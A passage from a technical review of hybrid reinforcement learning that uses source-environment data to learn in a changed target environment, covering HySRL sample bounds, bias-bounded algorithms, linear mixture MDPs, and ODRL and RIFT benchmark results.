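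To obtain a better rate, Qu and colleagues assume that the transition distributions for each state-action pair are either identical in the two environments or at least β apart in total variation distance. They also assume that for every state-action pair, some policy reaches it at some step with probability at least σ.

Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the target until it can tell which pairs have changed. It then uses source data for the unchanged pairs and collects more target data for the others. If B is the number of changed pairs, the target samples it needs are of order

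H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²,

or H³SA/ε² if that is smaller. The first term is the cost of learning the changed pairs, and the second is the cost of finding them.

Suppose 6 of the 64 state-action pairs have changed in a grid world with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, where β is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding the changed pairs takes about 164 million samples, regardless of ε. Learning from scratch takes only 51 million at ε = 0.1, so the agent should ignore the source data. At ε = 0.01, learning from scratch takes 5.1 billion samples and HySRL takes about 640 million, so the source data reduce the number of samples only when the agent needs a precise answer.

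These figures are useful for comparison, but not as forecasts. In Qu and colleagues' grid world of this size, the target had three squares that trapped the agent and the source had none. HySRL found the best policy after about a million target samples, sooner than a standard algorithm that used no source data. It also did well when they gave it a β of 0.45, which was above the true value.

This theory covers missing transitions if they are frequent, because a state-action pair belongs to the changed group when its unseen transitions have a total probability of at least β. If β is 0.5 and the only change is a missing transition with probability 0.01, the separation assumption fails, and HySRL would probably treat the pair as unchanged and use the source data for it. HySRL can also add a pair to the changed group if the source data contain too few visits to it, or none. Each pair that the source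 never reaches then requires about H³/ε² target samples, as many as a pair whose transitions have changed.

### Guarantees that need a limit on the difference

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, drop both of Qu and colleagues' assumptions. They argue that real differences can be of any size and that an agent may be unable to reach every state safely. Their algorithm instead needs an upper bound ν(s, a) on the summed absolute difference between the two environments' transition probabilities (twice the total variation distance).

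The algorithm makes two optimistic estimates of each action's value. One uses target data alone, and the other uses both datasets plus an allowance for the source's possible bias. It then uses the lower estimate, so in theory it does about as well as learning from the target alone even if the source is useless. If a designer suspects a missing transition at "start", they can set a high ν there so that the algorithm mostly ignores the source at "start" but still uses it elsewhere.

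When the goal is to choose a final policy, the number of source episodes needed to replace one target episode depends on a coverage number C. C is the largest ratio between how often the target's best policy visits a state-action pair in the target and how often that pair occurs in the source data (it is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' C). In the bound, a source episode counts as 1/C and a target episode as 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With C = 100 and four actions, 25 source episodes replace one target episode. Source data can't reduce the part of the bound that comes from bias, which is of order H²ν.

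In the falling-robot example, even the best policy sometimes falls. The source data never contain the fallen state, so C is infinite and source episodes do not improve the bound. The bound understates their value, because the robot can still learn from them what to do in "good", though not which way to roll.

The agent needs a value for ν. Wu and colleagues cite a bandit result that, without some prior knowledge of the difference, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over using target data alone. Their version for an unknown ν tries several guesses, and its guarantee can be worse than that of ordinary learning by a factor of H√(SA), which is 160 in the grid world above.

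Fewer target samples may suffice if a transition in one place provides information about others. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies environments where every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features. Source and target share the features but have different weights. If one feature represents ground that gives way, a robot that sinks in one place learns about every place with that feature, so it may need only a few target samples to make up for a source without sand. This advantage disappears if every transition has its own feature.

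Their algorithm also compares an estimate from target data with one from both datasets, and requires a limit on the distance between the two sets of weights. The difference it can tolerate shrinks in proportion to how well the source data cover the features. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) instead reweights source data, learns the remaining difference separately, and proves a regret bound that depends on the complexity of that difference rather than on the whole target.

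### The ODRL benchmark and newer comparisons

The theory gives rates, but for robots with continuous states the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. ODRL, by Lyu and colleagues, has 80 walking and running tasks, 24 tasks for a robot hand and the 18 mazes. The agent has either live access or a fixed log for the source, and likewise for the target, which makes four settings. When both are live, the agent takes a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. Fixed target logs contain 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for mazes. Lyu and colleagues kept these logs small because ordinary offline algorithms might not need the source if the target log were large.

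No method did best on every kind of task. PAR led on the walking robots but failed in the mazes and on the robot hand. An ordinary algorithm trained on pooled data from both environments did surprisingly well on many tasks. In the four mazes tested with live access to both environments, no method earned a meaningful return. A new wall is the benchmark's clearest case of missing transitions, but the mazes also give a reward only at the goal, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from missing support.

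Lyu and colleagues found no consistent relation between a policy's return in the source and its return in the target. The stated size of a change was not a reliable guide to target return either, since nearly every method did well on an ant with severely restricted ankles. ODRL's difficulty levels describe the size of the change to the robot or its surroundings, not the unseen mass.

ODRL's main results don't show how performance changes with more target data, because each setting has a fixed target budget. Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2026) varied the budget in *RIFT*. Their method learns how high-reward source transitions differ from low-reward ones, then applies the same change to low-reward target transitions to create synthetic data. The table gives average scores with 5,000 target transitions, calculated from their results. The tasks halve gravity or alter the robot's body. The STC method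 corrects source transitions towards the target.

| Method | All 24 tasks | Eight tasks with medium-quality logs |
|---|---|---|
| IQL on both logs | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| OTDF | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| STC | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| IQL, better of two source shares | not reported | 44.9 |
| RIFT | 54.9 | 56.4 |

The fourth row is the most informative. Won and colleagues trained their own version of IQL twice on each task, once with half of each batch from the source and once with no source data, and kept the better result. This simple method did nearly as well as STC. Some of the gain may come from differences in implementation, and they used returns measured in the target to choose between the two runs, which an engineer with only a fixed log could not do. RIFT had the same advantage, so its lead over this version of IQL is the fairer measure of what the synthetic data add.

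*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* predicts that typical offline algorithms will fail with only 5,000 target transitions. This prediction is too strong as a general rule, because in Yang and colleagues' tests of CEDGE, IQL did better with the target log alone than with the source and target logs together.

RIFT still beat the tuned IQL with 2,500 and 1,000 target transitions, but did worse with 500. Won and colleagues suggest that 500 transitions cover too little of the target to learn from or build on. They also warn that RIFT can't detect when a larger change in the environment has made its synthetic data wrong. A new wall would be a harder test. If the robot touched it once in a thousand steps, it would appear in only about five of 5,000 logged transitions.
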